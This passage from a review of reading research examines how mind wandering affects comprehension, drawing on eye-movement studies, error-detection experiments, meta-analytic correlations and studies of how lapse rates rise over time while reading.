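Schad and colleagues had predicted this order from their levels of inattention hypothesis. In a weak lapse, the reader still recognises words but no longer combines them into a coherent meaning. In a deep lapse, even word recognition suffers, and the levels of processing that depend on it fail too, as in Smallwood's cascade model.

Suppose a reader spends 25 per cent of the time in a weak lapse of attention and 15 per cent in a deep one. The reader will miss discourse errors during both kinds of lapse, which is 40 per cent of the time, but will miss invented words only during deep lapses, which is 15 per cent of the time. If every lapse cut off all processing, the reader would miss each kind of error 40 per cent of the time.

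However, all-or-none lapses could also produce the order if they differed in length. A moment's attention is enough to notice "begrothed", but a reader has to follow two sentences to notice a contradiction between them. Even a short lapse during either sentence could make the reader miss the contradiction.

To choose between these explanations, Schad and colleagues examined the students' eye movements over the 14 words before each error. They excluded cases where a student had looked at fewer than half the words in the sentence with the error, since that student may have been skimming. Students reread less before errors they missed, but the other eight general measures, such as average fixation times, did not differ.

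The researchers then looked at two more specific signs. The first was the wrap-up effect, the pause readers usually make on the last word of a phrase or sentence, apparently to put its meaning together. The second was the extra time readers spend on rare words, especially long ones. A weak lapse should reduce only the wrap-up effect, while a deep lapse should reduce both.

In the first half, the wrap-up effect was smaller before errors the students missed, but they still responded normally to long, rare words. In the second half, both responses were weaker before missed errors. Schad and colleagues concluded that the students' lapses were mostly weak at first and became deeper after they had spent a long time reading boring stories. The results for different kinds of error also suggested that lapses varied in depth. Both responses were weaker before students missed an invented word, but mainly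 the wrap-up effect was weaker before they missed gibberish or a contradiction.

The evidence for weak lapses is less solid than the evidence for deep ones. When Schad and colleagues accounted for word length and frequency, they found no reliable wrap-up effect across all the reading conditions together. The difference in this effect between noticed and missed errors did not reach the usual threshold for significance, although the difference between missed errors and error-free passages did. The change between the two halves may also be due to the type of errors rather than the time students had spent reading, because only the second half contained invented words, which the researchers say students miss only in deep lapses.

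Schad and colleagues also argue that differences in the length of lapses cannot explain the results. If all lapses were equally deep, they reason, a missed invented word would often reflect a brief lapse and a missed contradiction a longer one. But eye movements changed up to 20 words before a missed invented word, at least as early as they did before a missed contradiction.

This argument doesn't fully rule out all-or-none lapses. A student might read the 14 words before a contradiction attentively and drift off halfway through the contradiction. The researchers would then count those 14 words as part of a lapse, and the response to long, rare words during lapses would seem almost intact, as it did. This mixing should also have made the change in the wrap-up effect look smaller. It didn't, but the wrap-up effect was too unreliable to settle the matter.

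Schad reports in his thesis that the students' pupil sizes during the same task also fit the levels of inattention hypothesis. He interprets the pupil data as showing that off-task thought uses mental resources and goes with deep lapses. Schad and colleagues leave open what makes one lapse deeper than another, but they suggest that a failure of executive control might disrupt demanding work, such as connecting sentences, before it disrupts automatic work, such as recognising words.

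### Predicting a miss from one word

Schad and colleagues also tried to use how long a student had looked at a single earlier word to predict whether the student would miss an error. They chose words of ten or more letters, which came an average of 13 words before an invented word. They took 44 per cent, the share of errors that students missed in the second half, as the starting probability, then calculated how much a short or long look should change it.

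| Time spent looking at the long word | If the word was rare | If the word was common |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 milliseconds | 60% chance of a miss | 42% chance of a miss |
| 500 milliseconds or more | 33% chance of a miss | 63% chance of a miss |

Students were more likely to miss the error when they had hurried over a rare word or lingered on a common one. A long or short look did not by itself indicate a lapse, which may help explain why average fixation times have been such an inconsistent sign of mind wandering.

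The best predictions, made almost five seconds before the student reached the error, were correct 68.3 per cent of the time. Schad and colleagues suggest that combining several words would do better. But they had chosen the words and errors for which they expected the largest effect, and the figure comes from the best of many cut-offs. It is also only modestly better than always predicting that the student would notice the error. That guess would probably have been right more than 56 per cent of the time, because the students noticed 56 per cent of all errors in the second half and were better at noticing invented words than other kinds.

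### Attentive readers miss errors too

A missed error is evidence of mind wandering only if an attentive reader would have noticed it. Huang and Staub (2021) argue in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* that attentive readers overlook some errors very often. They open with a paragraph from *The Old Man and the Sea*, changed to repeat "the", leave out "to" and swap "help" and "him", and they expect many skilled readers to miss at least one change.

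They support this with experiments from their own laboratory, in which people read one sentence at a time. After each sentence that might contain an error, people said whether anything was wrong with it, and after the others they answered a comprehension question. Staub and others left out or repeated words in one experiment, and Huang and Staub swapped neighbouring words in similar experiments, as in "The boy on sat the school bus". In a small follow-up, 17 children aged seven and eight read the sentences from the first experiment.

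| Error | Adults who noticed | Children who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | about 90% | 70% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | about 86% | not tested |
| Missing "the" | 67% | 31% |
| Repeated "the" | 46% | 18% |

The children also said that something was wrong with 17 per cent of the correct sentences, so they effectively could not detect a repeated "the". They read slowly, rarely skipped the important words and answered 92 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, so neither rushing nor poor comprehension explains why they missed it. Even adults who had looked directly at both copies of "the" noticed the repetition only 66 per cent of the time.

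When adults missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved as they did in correct sentences, with no sign of haste or difficulty. Huang and Staub take this as evidence that the readers were not skimming or inattentive. That may be too strong, because mind wandering changes eye movements so little on average that a lapse could easily go undetected. The difference between errors is more persuasive evidence, since the adults missed 54 per cent of repeated "the"s but only about 10 per cent of repeated nouns. Lapses deep enough to make them miss a repeated noun can therefore explain few of the missed "the"s. A weaker lapse might make them miss only the "the", but they would have to have been in one nearly half the time, while reading single sentences and expecting to be asked about errors.

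Huang and Staub favour an explanation called the noisy channel theory, which Gibson and others developed. On this theory, people know that writers make slips and that they misread things themselves, so they look for the message that most probably lies behind the words. They do this by weighing two probabilities:

P(intended message | words seen) ∝ P(intended message) × P(words seen | intended message)

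Someone who reads "The mother gave the candle the daughter" will probably conclude that the daughter received the candle, because that is more plausible and "to" is easy to leave out. People are less willing to ignore the unwanted "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers seldom add one by accident. Similarly, readers may dismiss a repeated "the" as one word seen twice more easily than they would a repeated noun.

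The theory implies that people perceive an error and then correct it, yet Huang and Staub found almost no disturbance in eye movements when people missed one. They suggest that readers sometimes hold two words in mind before fitting either into the sentence. A reader could then put "on" and "sat" in the right order without their eyes slowing down.

This objection weakens the results of Schad and colleagues but doesn't overturn them. As Huang and Staub acknowledge, Schad and colleagues planted much more obvious errors, such as swapping two nouns that were far apart in a sentence. The noisy channel theory predicts that people will rarely repair such errors, because writers rarely make them. Schad and colleagues also found that students' eye movements had changed before they reached the errors they missed, and repairing an error can't explain a change that came before it.

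But some errors were hard even for attentive students. The researchers left 12 per cent of the errors out of the eye-movement analysis because fewer than 30 per cent of students had noticed them. Students missed gibberish most often, and the researchers acknowledge that people may automatically reorder it into something sensible. They also point out that students missed about 40 per cent of errors, and that people's minds seem to wander for a similar share of daily life. This is weak evidence that missed errors reflect mind wandering, because the percentage would have been different with another mix of errors.

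### Jokes in place of errors

Zhang and colleagues tested attention without asking people to look for errors, using jokes whose last word forces the reader to reinterpret what came before. In one, a speaker has loved only one woman for more than 40 years and hopes that his wife "will never know". Ending the text with "forget" instead removes the joke, so an attentive reader should look back more after "know" than after "forget".

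Forty-seven students at the University of Michigan read 23 jokes and 23 controls, scattered among 480 ordinary texts. They did not know beforehand that any were jokes. After each joke or control, a probe asked whether their attention had been on the text. At the end, they tried to recall the missing last words.

When the students said they had been paying attention, they looked back more from the endings of jokes than from the endings of controls, and they remembered the jokes better. Both differences were generally smaller when their minds had wandered. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a preregistered second experiment. Because they compared jokes read attentively with jokes read during a lapse, they did not have to assume that anyone who failed to react to a joke had been mind wandering.

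They still depended on the students' reports, and a student who saw no point in a text may have inferred from this that their attention had lapsed.

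## What lapses cost in comprehension

A reader who misses one sentence in a long text may lose little, but the loss is greater when later parts of the text depend on that sentence. Detective stories contain many such sentences, so they are useful for measuring how lapses in attention affect comprehension.

### Losing track of a villain

Smallwood and colleagues used Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Red-Headed League", cut to about 5,000 words. In the story, a pawnbroker tells Sherlock Holmes that a mysterious league has been paying him to sit in an office and copy out an encyclopaedia. The pawnbroker's assistant, Vincent Spaulding, who works for half the usual wage and spends much of his time in the cellar, had encouraged him to take the job. Spaulding is really a criminal named John Clay, who wants his employer out of the shop while he digs a tunnel to a nearby bank. A reader has to connect several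 small facts to suspect him before Holmes explains the plot.

People read the story one word at a time and reported whether their minds were wandering. Those who were off task when the text gave a critical clue were less likely to work out who the villain was. Mooneyham and Schooler report that mind wandering was associated with failure to identify the villain beyond its effect on memory for the text, so forgetting does not fully explain the result. A reader might remember both the half wages and the bank without connecting them, and so still have a situation model in which the assistant is harmless.

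Zoning out, or mind wandering without awareness, harmed comprehension most when it happened early in the story. This may be because readers interpret each new sentence using the model of the story they already have. For example, someone who missed the half wages has less reason to wonder about the cellar.

Smallwood and colleagues found that successful readers zoned out less when the text revealed a clue. Attention to the clues may have allowed them to solve the mystery, but readers who already suspected Spaulding may also have read more attentively whenever he was mentioned. The strong influence of early lapses favours the first explanation, because readers have no suspicion to hold their attention early in the story. People who enjoy detective stories could also both attend from the start and guess better.

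Lapses probably harm comprehension more with the word-by-word display than on an ordinary page, because these readers could not go back and reread when they noticed that they had drifted.

### How strong the link is

Most researchers correlate how often each person's mind wandered with that person's score on a comprehension test, rather than tying lapses to particular clues. A correlation of zero would mean that the two were unrelated, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which scores fell as mind wandering increased.

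The most systematic meta-analysis of these correlations in reading pools 73 of them from 25 papers, with 3,926 participants. D'Mello and Mills (2021), in *Mind wandering during reading*, combined 25 results from their own laboratory with the reading results from an earlier meta-analysis by Randall and others, which covered many kinds of mental task. *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* (2022) covers learning in general and reports that students spend an average of about 30 per cent of their time off task.

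| What the researchers pooled | Average correlation | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, 25 papers | −0.21 | 4% |
| Reading, D'Mello and Mills | −0.31 | 10% |
| Educational activities, *Task-unrelated thought during educational activities* | −0.27 | 7% |
| Many kinds of mental task, Randall and others | −0.24 | 6% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which gives the share of the variance in comprehension that can be predicted from how often people's minds wandered. Variance measures how widely people's scores are spread. For a correlation of −0.21, the share is 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent reflects other factors, such as vocabulary, knowledge of the subject and luck with the questions.

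If lapses and test scores both follow a normal curve, a correlation of −0.21 implies that about 57 per cent of readers who lapse less than the median will score above the median on the test, compared with 43 per cent of those who lapse more. At −0.27, the figures are 59 and 41 per cent. Anyone trying to identify poor comprehenders from their lapses alone would therefore be wrong very often.

The difference in scores is also modest. In the word-by-word experiment where a program predicted lapses, people read the same shortened Holmes story and answered 23 questions. Their scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With a correlation of −0.21, a reader one standard deviation above average for lapses should score about 3 points below average, which is less than one question.

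These figures probably understate the true relationship, because both measurements are rough. A handful of probes gives an unreliable estimate of how often a person's mind wanders, and a short test gives an unreliable estimate of what the person understood. Random error in either one pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the lapse measure × reliability of the test)

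Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. Suppose it is 0.5 for the probes and 0.7 for the test. Dividing an observed correlation of −0.21 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, 0.59, would then give a true correlation of about −0.36, or 13 per cent of the variance. The reading meta-analysis uses correlations between scores as they were measured, so imperfect reliability weakens its average.

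Even a perfectly measured correlation between lapses and comprehension would not show how much a single lapse reduces comprehension, because the correlation also depends on how much lapse rates vary between readers. If everyone's mind wandered for exactly a fifth of the time, and everyone lost everything they read during that fifth, there would be no correlation, because nobody lapsed more than anyone else.

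The meta-analysis of the 25 papers argues that its result matters in practice, comparing it with two-thirds of a year's growth in reading comprehension at primary school and a third of the effect of remedial teaching. The comparison is shaky because researchers usually express growth and the effects of teaching as differences between averages, which are not on the same scale as a correlation. It also suggests that readers who stopped lapsing would gain that much, which a correlation cannot establish.

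The average correlation seems fairly stable. It moved only from −0.21 to −0.23 when the researchers combined the results within each paper into one figure. One of their tests showed some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and another showed none. A method that fills in results that seem to be missing added 13 studies and moved the correlation to −0.25. Publication bias would normally exaggerate an effect, so this correction, which made the effect larger, gives little reason to think that journals have inflated it. However, the researchers left out unpublished work.

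### When the link changes

Results vary across studies more than chance would produce. Varao-Sousa and others found a significant negative correlation between mind wandering and comprehension among people reading silently, but not among people reading aloud. In *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, people who said they were more on task understood more when reading was their only task. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence of this link. Perhaps the second task impaired everyone's reading so much that differences in mind wandering no longer mattered much.

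The same experiment offers some evidence about how lapses harm comprehension. Practised readers' eyes might normally move along a line without much thought, but these readers had to press the space bar for every word. In the single-task condition, their comprehension was still correlated with their ratings, so pressing a key for each word was evidently not enough to keep their minds on the story.

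In the reading meta-analysis, the correlation was similar for stories and informative texts, for long and short texts, and for different kinds of question. Text difficulty and readers' interest did not significantly change it either.

Some of these null results rest on very little evidence. Only four of the 73 correlations came with any data on difficulty, and 38 came with the length of the text. The test for interest was also indirect. It checked whether the link between lapses and comprehension was stronger in studies where lapses were closely related to interest, rather than comparing interesting texts with dull ones. Most of the texts were informative and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so there were few results from other kinds of text and test for comparison.

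The correlation between mind wandering and comprehension became more negative by about 0.016 with each year of age, so it would be 0.16 stronger in people of 22 than in children of 12. The researchers suggest that mind wandering is so common among young people that it does little to distinguish one from another, while adults who still lapse often may have unusual trouble keeping other thoughts out. Children might also report their lapses less accurately, which would weaken their correlation even if lapses harmed their comprehension just as much.

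### Probes, key presses and questionnaires

The largest difference came from how researchers measured mind wandering. Thought probes during reading gave an average correlation of −0.23 with comprehension. Questionnaires about mind wandering in daily life gave a correlation close to zero, about 0.3 higher. People who often daydream in daily life don't necessarily do so while reading a test passage.

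A questionnaire could also show no relationship between mind wandering and comprehension because it mixes two types of mind wandering, even if each type is related to comprehension. In *Mind wandering may both promote and impair learning*, Soemer, Gericke and Schiefele (2023) had 200 people rate their everyday mind wandering in one session and read texts in another. They distinguished a "positive-constructive" type, which includes pleasant or useful daydreams, from a "poor-attention" type, which is difficulty in keeping the mind on anything. Some forms of the positive-constructive type were associated with more thoughts about the text, perhaps because people who habitually play with ideas also do so with the ideas they read.

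It is hard to say whether probe-caught or self-caught lapses are the better guide. D'Mello and Mills warn that people may answer probes with what they think the experimenter wants to hear, and that people who report their own lapses can report only those they notice.

When readers press a key each time they catch their mind wandering, the count depends on both how often they lapse and how often they notice. Suppose two people each lapse ten times in a chapter. One notices eight and rereads the lines they missed, while the other notices two. The first person presses the key four times as often but probably understands more. If enough readers differ in this way, self-caught lapses could be uncorrelated with comprehension even though lapses impair it.

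Researchers have also reported a negative relationship between self-caught lapses and comprehension. Among the 132 students who read about soap bubbles, key presses marking lapses correlated with comprehension at −0.21. The reading meta-analysis detected no difference between the methods, but it had little chance of detecting one because it contains about 56 correlations from probes and only two from self-caught lapses. Researchers could settle the matter by collecting both kinds of report from the same readers, and D'Mello and Mills cite evidence from Varao-Sousa and Kingstone that probes do not disrupt self-caught reports.

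### Which comes first

A negative correlation between mind wandering and comprehension could arise because lapses make people miss things, or because people's minds wander when they do not understand. A reader who can no longer follow an argument may start thinking about something else.

There is good evidence that trouble with a text can cause lapses. Feng and others found more mind wandering in difficult versions of texts than in easy ones. According to the reading meta-analysis, people with reading disorders mind-wandered more when they had to read for themselves than when software read the text to them. The meta-analysis also argues that readers with a small vocabulary or weak grammar may drift for the same reason, because working out the words and sentences leaves them less able to keep other thoughts away. It proposes that mind wandering and comprehension can each affect the other,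 whereas in Smallwood's cascade model lapses always come first.

The way researchers ask about lapses may create part of the correlation between lapses and poor comprehension. D'Mello and Mills note that the usual instructions, which mention having no idea what one just read, encourage people to monitor their comprehension instead of their thoughts. Readers may then press the key to report a lapse because they are confused.

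Measures that do not ask readers anything avoid this problem. D'Mello and Mills describe an experiment in which Zhou and others recorded the electrical activity of people's brains at rest, then tracked how closely their brain activity during reading resembled it. The closer the resemblance, the less people understood. This does not show whether the resting pattern or the poor understanding came first, but people's opinions of their own reading cannot explain the result. The weakness is the assumption that brain activity resembling rest indicates mind wandering, since a sleepy reader might produce a similar pattern.

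Lapses and poor comprehension may also have a common cause, such as low interest or low working memory capacity. Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation remains when a third factor is held constant. Suppose that interest correlates with lapses at −0.4 and with comprehension at 0.3. Interest alone would then produce a correlation of −0.12 between lapses and comprehension, which is the product of the two figures. Subtracting this from the observed correlation of −0.21 leaves −0.09, and adjusting for the variance that interest explains in each measure gives about −0.10. In this example, interest would account for about half of the apparent effect of lapses on comprehension.

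Interest does not change the strength of the correlation, but this finding does not help determine whether a common cause explains it. A common cause could produce the whole correlation, with the same strength at every level of interest.

Comparing a reader with himself removes many common causes, since his vocabulary and general ability are the same on page 3 as on page 30. In *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*, researchers had people read several texts and related mind wandering during each text to the questions answered correctly about it. Their statistical model gave each reader a separate starting level:

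score on a text = average + reader's usual difference from the average + b × mind wandering during the text + error

The estimate of b was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.02, so people did worse on the texts during which their minds had wandered. This is better evidence than a correlation between people, although an estimate from this kind of model can still partly reflect differences between them. The texts also varied in difficulty, and a hard text could both make minds wander and make the questions harder to answer.

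The researchers estimated that about 88.5 per cent of the effect of difficulty on comprehension was direct. The other 11.5 per cent came from readers' minds wandering more during difficult texts. The calculation assumes that mind wandering comes before the failure to understand. If readers' minds wandered only after they stopped understanding, some of the 11.5 per cent would also be a direct effect of difficulty. The researchers had no hypothesis about the split in advance, so it is a first estimate.

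Mooneyham and Schooler describe an experiment by Mrazek and others that tested whether people's minds wander because they can't cope with a task. It used a span test, in which people try to remember a series of items while solving sums. If so, mind wandering should predict mistakes only on the longest series. It also predicted mistakes on the shortest ones, where few people should have been struggling. A similar test for reading would look for lost information in passages that nearly everyone finds easy. Mooneyham and Schooler also report that people are worse at answering questions about what they read just before reporting a lapse. This ties the loss to a particular moment, but a difficult sentence at that moment could still cause both the lapse and the poor answers.

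Experimenters can also make lapses more likely in ways unrelated to the text. Kopp and others found that people who reviewed their plans for the near future just before reading were more likely to mind-wander as they read. Trouble with the text can't explain those extra lapses, because the readers reviewed their plans before they saw the text.

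## How lapses increase with time and length of text

People's minds wander more the longer they read, and also if they review their plans beforehand. Most researchers report a single lapse rate for a whole session, which hides the increase over time. For example, *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading* reports that readers think about something unrelated to the text about 30 per cent of the time. That average could describe someone whose mind wanders equally often on every page, or someone who reads the first pages closely and spends half of the last ones thinking about something else.

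### Eight passages in a row

Forrin, Mills and colleagues (2020), in *TL;DR*, tracked lapses from one passage to the next. Eighty students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each read eight passages of about 500 words, chosen at random from a set of twelve. The passages came from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as Pompeii and Sartre. Students pressed the space bar to see more text and could not go back.

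The computer interrupted each passage twice, 10 to 30 seconds after the start and 10 to 30 seconds after the midpoint. Each time, students reported whether they were on task, mind wandering intentionally or mind wandering unintentionally. After each passage they rated its difficulty and interest from 0 to 10 and answered four multiple-choice questions. The reading took 23 minutes on average, within a session of up to an hour.

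| Passage | Unintentional lapses | Intentional lapses | All lapses | Correct answers | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3% | 14% | 52% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 17% | 7% | 24% | 57% | 4.20 |
| 3 | 18% | 13% | 30% | 25% (probably a misprint) | 4.38 |
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 36% | 54% | 3.84 |
| 5 | 21% | 17% | 38% | 54% | 4.05 |
| 6 | 22% | 15% | 37% | 53% | 3.85 |
| 7 | 30% | 17% | 47% | 47% | 3.56 |
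| 8 | 30% | 15% | 46% | 43% | 3.47 |

The share of probes that detected a lapse rose from 14 to 46 per cent. Different students read different passages, so the later passages were no duller on average than the earlier ones. About two-thirds of the increase had occurred by the fourth passage, after some ten minutes of reading. Intentional lapses stopped increasing after the fifth passage, while unintentional ones were most common in the last two.

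The score of 25 per cent for the third passage is what students would get by guessing, and the scores before and after it are 57 and 54 per cent. The 25 per cent score also conflicts with the paper's averages of 53 per cent for passages shown in short sections and 51 per cent for those shown in long ones, which would require a score of about 56 per cent on the third passage.

Even without that figure, comprehension declined. Forrin and colleagues estimated that students lost about 1.4 percentage points with each passage, or 10 points between the first and the last. The increase in lapses probably explains only part of this decline. Students scored about 15 points lower on a passage when both probes caught a lapse than when neither did. If lapses caused that whole difference, an increase from 14 to 46 per cent would lower scores by about 5 points, or half the decline. Haste may explain some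 of the rest, since students spent about eight seconds less on each successive passage.

Lapses also increased within passages, from 31 per cent at the first probe to 37 per cent at the second, roughly a minute and a half later. Unintentional lapses rose from 19 to 25 per cent, while intentional ones stayed at 12 per cent. Forrin and colleagues suggest that lapses increase because readers have to fit more and more details into a mental picture of the text, which is harder when they cannot look back.

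If this increase had carried over in full, each passage would have begun about 12 points above the one before. The actual increase from passage to passage was less than 5 points, so some students' attention probably recovered between passages, perhaps because the topic was new or they had just answered questions. But the estimate of the increase within a passage is imprecise, and the recovery may have been smaller than these figures suggest.

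The students also rated later passages as less interesting but no harder, which suggests that boredom mattered more than difficulty. This would fit the view that motivation wanes over time, which Brosowsky et al. (2020) set out to test. But the students rated each passage after reading it, and someone who has missed half of a passage may find it dull for that reason.

### How much text is on the screen

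Forrin and colleagues also varied how much text the students saw at once. Half of each student's passages appeared one sentence at a time, about 13 words to a screen. The other half appeared in sections of two to six sentences, averaging about 30 words to a screen. The words were the same in both versions.

| Average per passage | Short sections | Long sections |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional lapses | 20% | 24% |
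| Intentional lapses | 11% | 13% |
| All lapses | 31% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 53% | 51% |
| Difficulty rating | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| Interest rating | 3.99 | 3.90 |

The differences in unintentional lapses, all lapses and difficulty ratings were statistically significant, and the others were not. Forrin and colleagues conclude that people's attention slips unintentionally when they face a long section. That is a reasonable interpretation of the unintentional lapses, but the evidence that long sections leave intentional lapses unchanged is weaker. Intentional lapses were also slightly more common with long sections, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The researchers tested the two kinds of lapse separately and did not test whether section length affected one more than the other.

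Their explanation is that readers, perhaps without realising it, judge how much effort a text will need by how much of it is on the screen. If the effort seems too great for the likely benefit, readers pay less attention, much as the opportunity cost model of Kurzban and colleagues would predict. In support of this, students rated identical passages as harder when they came in longer sections. However, some students may have found the passages harder because their minds had wandered more.

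Another possible explanation is that each key press gave a wandering reader a chance to notice the lapse. A student had to press the space bar about 41 times to get through a passage in short sections, but only about 17 times in long ones. Earlier evidence suggests that key presses alone do not keep people's minds on a story, but they could still have a small effect.

A "long" section in this experiment was also only about as long as one or two ordinary newspaper sentences. The same group's earlier experiments, in which full pages led to more lapses than single sentences, are closer to normal reading. The long version never contained more text in total in any of these comparisons, so they do not show whether people give up sooner when they know a report is 40 pages long.

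### Lapse rates minute by minute

*Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (Zanesco, Denkova and Jha, 2025) is the largest study of how lapses change over time. Zanesco and colleagues reanalysed the original data from 68 research reports. The data included almost half a million probe responses from more than 10,000 people, who did tasks ranging from pressing keys to watching lectures. For each group of participants, they estimated how often people were off task at the start and how quickly this changed.

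Lapses became more common in 73 of the 79 groups who gave yes-or-no answers and whose data included the time of each probe. Seven of these 79 groups, with 663 people in total, were reading, and lapses became more common in six of them.

The estimates are in log-odds, because a straight line drawn through percentages would eventually pass 100. The odds of a lapse are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

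log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If p, the chance that a reader is off task, is 25 per cent, the odds are 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one-third, and the log-odds are about −1.1. At 50 per cent the log-odds are zero, and above that they are positive. To turn log-odds back into a chance, the formula is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For the experiment in *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty*, Zanesco and colleagues estimated that the log-odds of being off task were −1.090 at the start and increased by 0.028 a minute. By this estimate, the chance of being off task rises from 25 per cent at the start to 44 per cent after 30 minutes, when the log-odds are −1.090 + 30 × 0.028 = −0.25.

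The same calculation gives very different results for two other groups of readers, one from an experiment by Smeekens and Kane (2016) and the other from *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* (Steindorf, Pink and colleagues, 2023), in which people read most of "The Red-Headed League" in German. Zanesco and colleagues also fitted curves that allow the increase to speed up or slow down, and the table includes both.

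| Readers | Model | Start | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty* | Straight line | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| | Curve | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| Smeekens and Kane | Straight line | 12% | 31% | 61% |
| | Curve | 10% | 34% | 37% |
| Steindorf and colleagues | Straight line | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| | Curve | 11% | 13% | 16% |

These figures describe a typical reader. The average across all readers would be a little closer to 50 per cent, because people differ widely. This may be why 38.9 per cent of probes in the first experiment caught lapses, although the midpoint of the straight line is 34 per cent.

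A figure for 30 minutes means little if the readers had stopped by then. In the first experiment, people read ten non-fiction texts for three minutes each, or 30 minutes in total. Steindorf and colleagues showed the story at the pace of a 33-minute audio recording. Zanesco and colleagues do not list how long Smeekens and Kane's task took, so the 61 per cent figure may be an extrapolation.

The curve gives a second reason to doubt the 61 per cent figure. It nearly matches the straight line at 15 minutes, but by 30 minutes the line is 24 points higher. The curve is also uncertain, because Zanesco and colleagues report how much it bends to only three decimal places. At 30 minutes, that rounding could move the curve about ten points in either direction, both for Smeekens and Kane's readers and for the readers of the non-fiction texts. Still, the increase evidently slowed in both groups.

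Lapses followed a similar course among the students who read Wikipedia passages. Zanesco and colleagues' curve for them rises from about 10 per cent at the first probe to a peak at about the fourteenth, and ends at 42 per cent at the sixteenth. Lapses also level off in some tasks that don't involve reading. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance* describes 30 people who did a vigilance task in four blocks. Their minds wandered more in the second block than in the first, and the rate then stayed about the same.

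Mind wandering doesn't always level off so soon. In *Measuring Mind Wandering During Online Lectures Assessed With EEG*, 48 people reported more mind wandering as a lecture went on, with a pronounced difference between the 15-minute and 30-minute marks.

Medical Xpress' *Our minds drift more as tasks drag on, researchers find* (2024) says that people are typically thinking about something else at least half the time towards the end of a task. This is too high for most of the reading groups. On the straight-line estimates, only two of the seven exceed 50 per cent at 30 minutes, and three are at about 20 per cent or lower. The article also quotes Zanesco as saying that the researchers found no systematic differences between easy and difficult tasks.

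Zanesco and colleagues also compared reading with the sustained attention to response task, which requires repetitive key presses. Readers' minds wandered less at the start, and their lapses increased more slowly. After 15 minutes, the estimated lapse rate was about 25 per cent for reading and 55 per cent for the key-pressing task. This is a reason not to apply lapse rates from monotonous laboratory tasks to people reading a report.

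### Why some readers drift faster than others

Several differences between the experiments could explain why lapses rose from 25 to 44 per cent among the non-fiction readers but only from 11 to 15 per cent among Steindorf and colleagues' Sherlock Holmes readers. The non-fiction readers saw pages of about 400 words and moved to an unrelated text every three minutes. The Sherlock Holmes readers followed the plot of one detective story and saw about 29 words at a time.

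Short sections are probably not the whole explanation. Steindorf and colleagues had another 81 people listen to the story while looking at a blank screen. According to Zanesco and colleagues' figures, the chance that a listener was off task rose from 14 to 21 per cent in 30 minutes, which is still low. The conditions were not especially favourable, because half of the readers saw the text against a speckled background and half of the listeners heard hiss over the voice, both of which increased mind wandering. The story itself therefore seems to have held people's attention, though each experiment had different participants, who may simply have differed in how attentive they were.

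People who start out distracted may also have less room to get worse. In *Mind wandering during attention performance*, 90 people answered 25 probes during a reading task. Those with many symptoms of inattention of the kind associated with ADHD reported more lapses in the first half of the task than those with few. The two groups were equal in the second half, because lapses increased sharply among people with few symptoms and less among the others. The rate of increase measured in one group of readers may therefore not apply to another, even with the same text.

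Some of the differences between slopes may be due to chance or to problems with the estimates. The only reading group whose lapses declined, from an experiment by Stanley and others, went from 23 to 20 per cent in 30 minutes, a change well within the margin of error. For Steindorf and colleagues' readers, the straight-line model gives the starting log-odds a standard error of 0.001, which is implausibly small for 94 people, while the curve fitted to the same readers has a standard error of 0.272. The slope for these readers is probably much less certain than its standard error of 0.001 implies, and their lapses may have increased faster than the table suggests, or not at all.

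### Whether probes cause part of the increase

Everyone in these experiments had to answer probes, which could themselves have changed how often people reported lapses. Forrin and colleagues mention that probes might interfere with readers' understanding of the text or signal that mind wandering is acceptable. People might also become more willing to admit to lapses after doing so a few times without consequences. In either case, reports of mind wandering could increase even if attention stayed the same.

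Forrin and colleagues point out that students in an earlier experiment understood a text equally well with or without probes. This is only indirect evidence that probes don't affect how often people report lapses, since they could do so without changing test scores. Probes also can't explain the difference between short and long sections, because both versions had the same number of probes at similar times.

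People report more mind wandering when probes are further apart, and *Mind wandering on command* reports that this holds for spontaneous mind wandering but hardly for deliberate mind wandering. If frequent probes call people back to the task but lose this effect as people get used to them, that loss would explain part of the increase in lapses over time.

Zanesco and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. In studies with longer intervals between probes, people's minds wandered more at the start, but lapses then increased more slowly. The log-odds of a lapse initially rose by 0.128 a minute with a typical interval, and by about 0.070 a minute when the interval was one minute longer. But these comparisons are between different experiments, and researchers may probe more often in tasks where attention declines quickly.

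Other measures suggest that most of the increase is real. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Intra-Individual Associations between Mind Wandering and Response Time Variability*, had 310 people do the key-pressing task for 10 minutes and 144 do it for 20. Reports of mind wandering increased in both groups, and response times became more erratic in the people whose reports increased most. Both changes were smaller in people who said they were more motivated. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* reports a similar link between mind wandering and worsening performance in two studies of 730 people. Greater willingness to admit lapses would not explain why performance worsened.

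Probes could still have caused both changes, for example by tiring people. However, long before psychologists began to use probes, they observed that performance on monotonous tasks declines with time. The students who looked for planted errors in Schad and colleagues' study answered no probes either, and their lapses also seemed to deepen with time, though the kinds of error had also changed. An experimenter could settle the question by probing each reader only once, some after five minutes and others after 30. If readers probed for the first time at 30 minutes lapsed as often as those who had already answered a dozen probes, probes would not be responsible for the increase.

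### Reading for more than an hour

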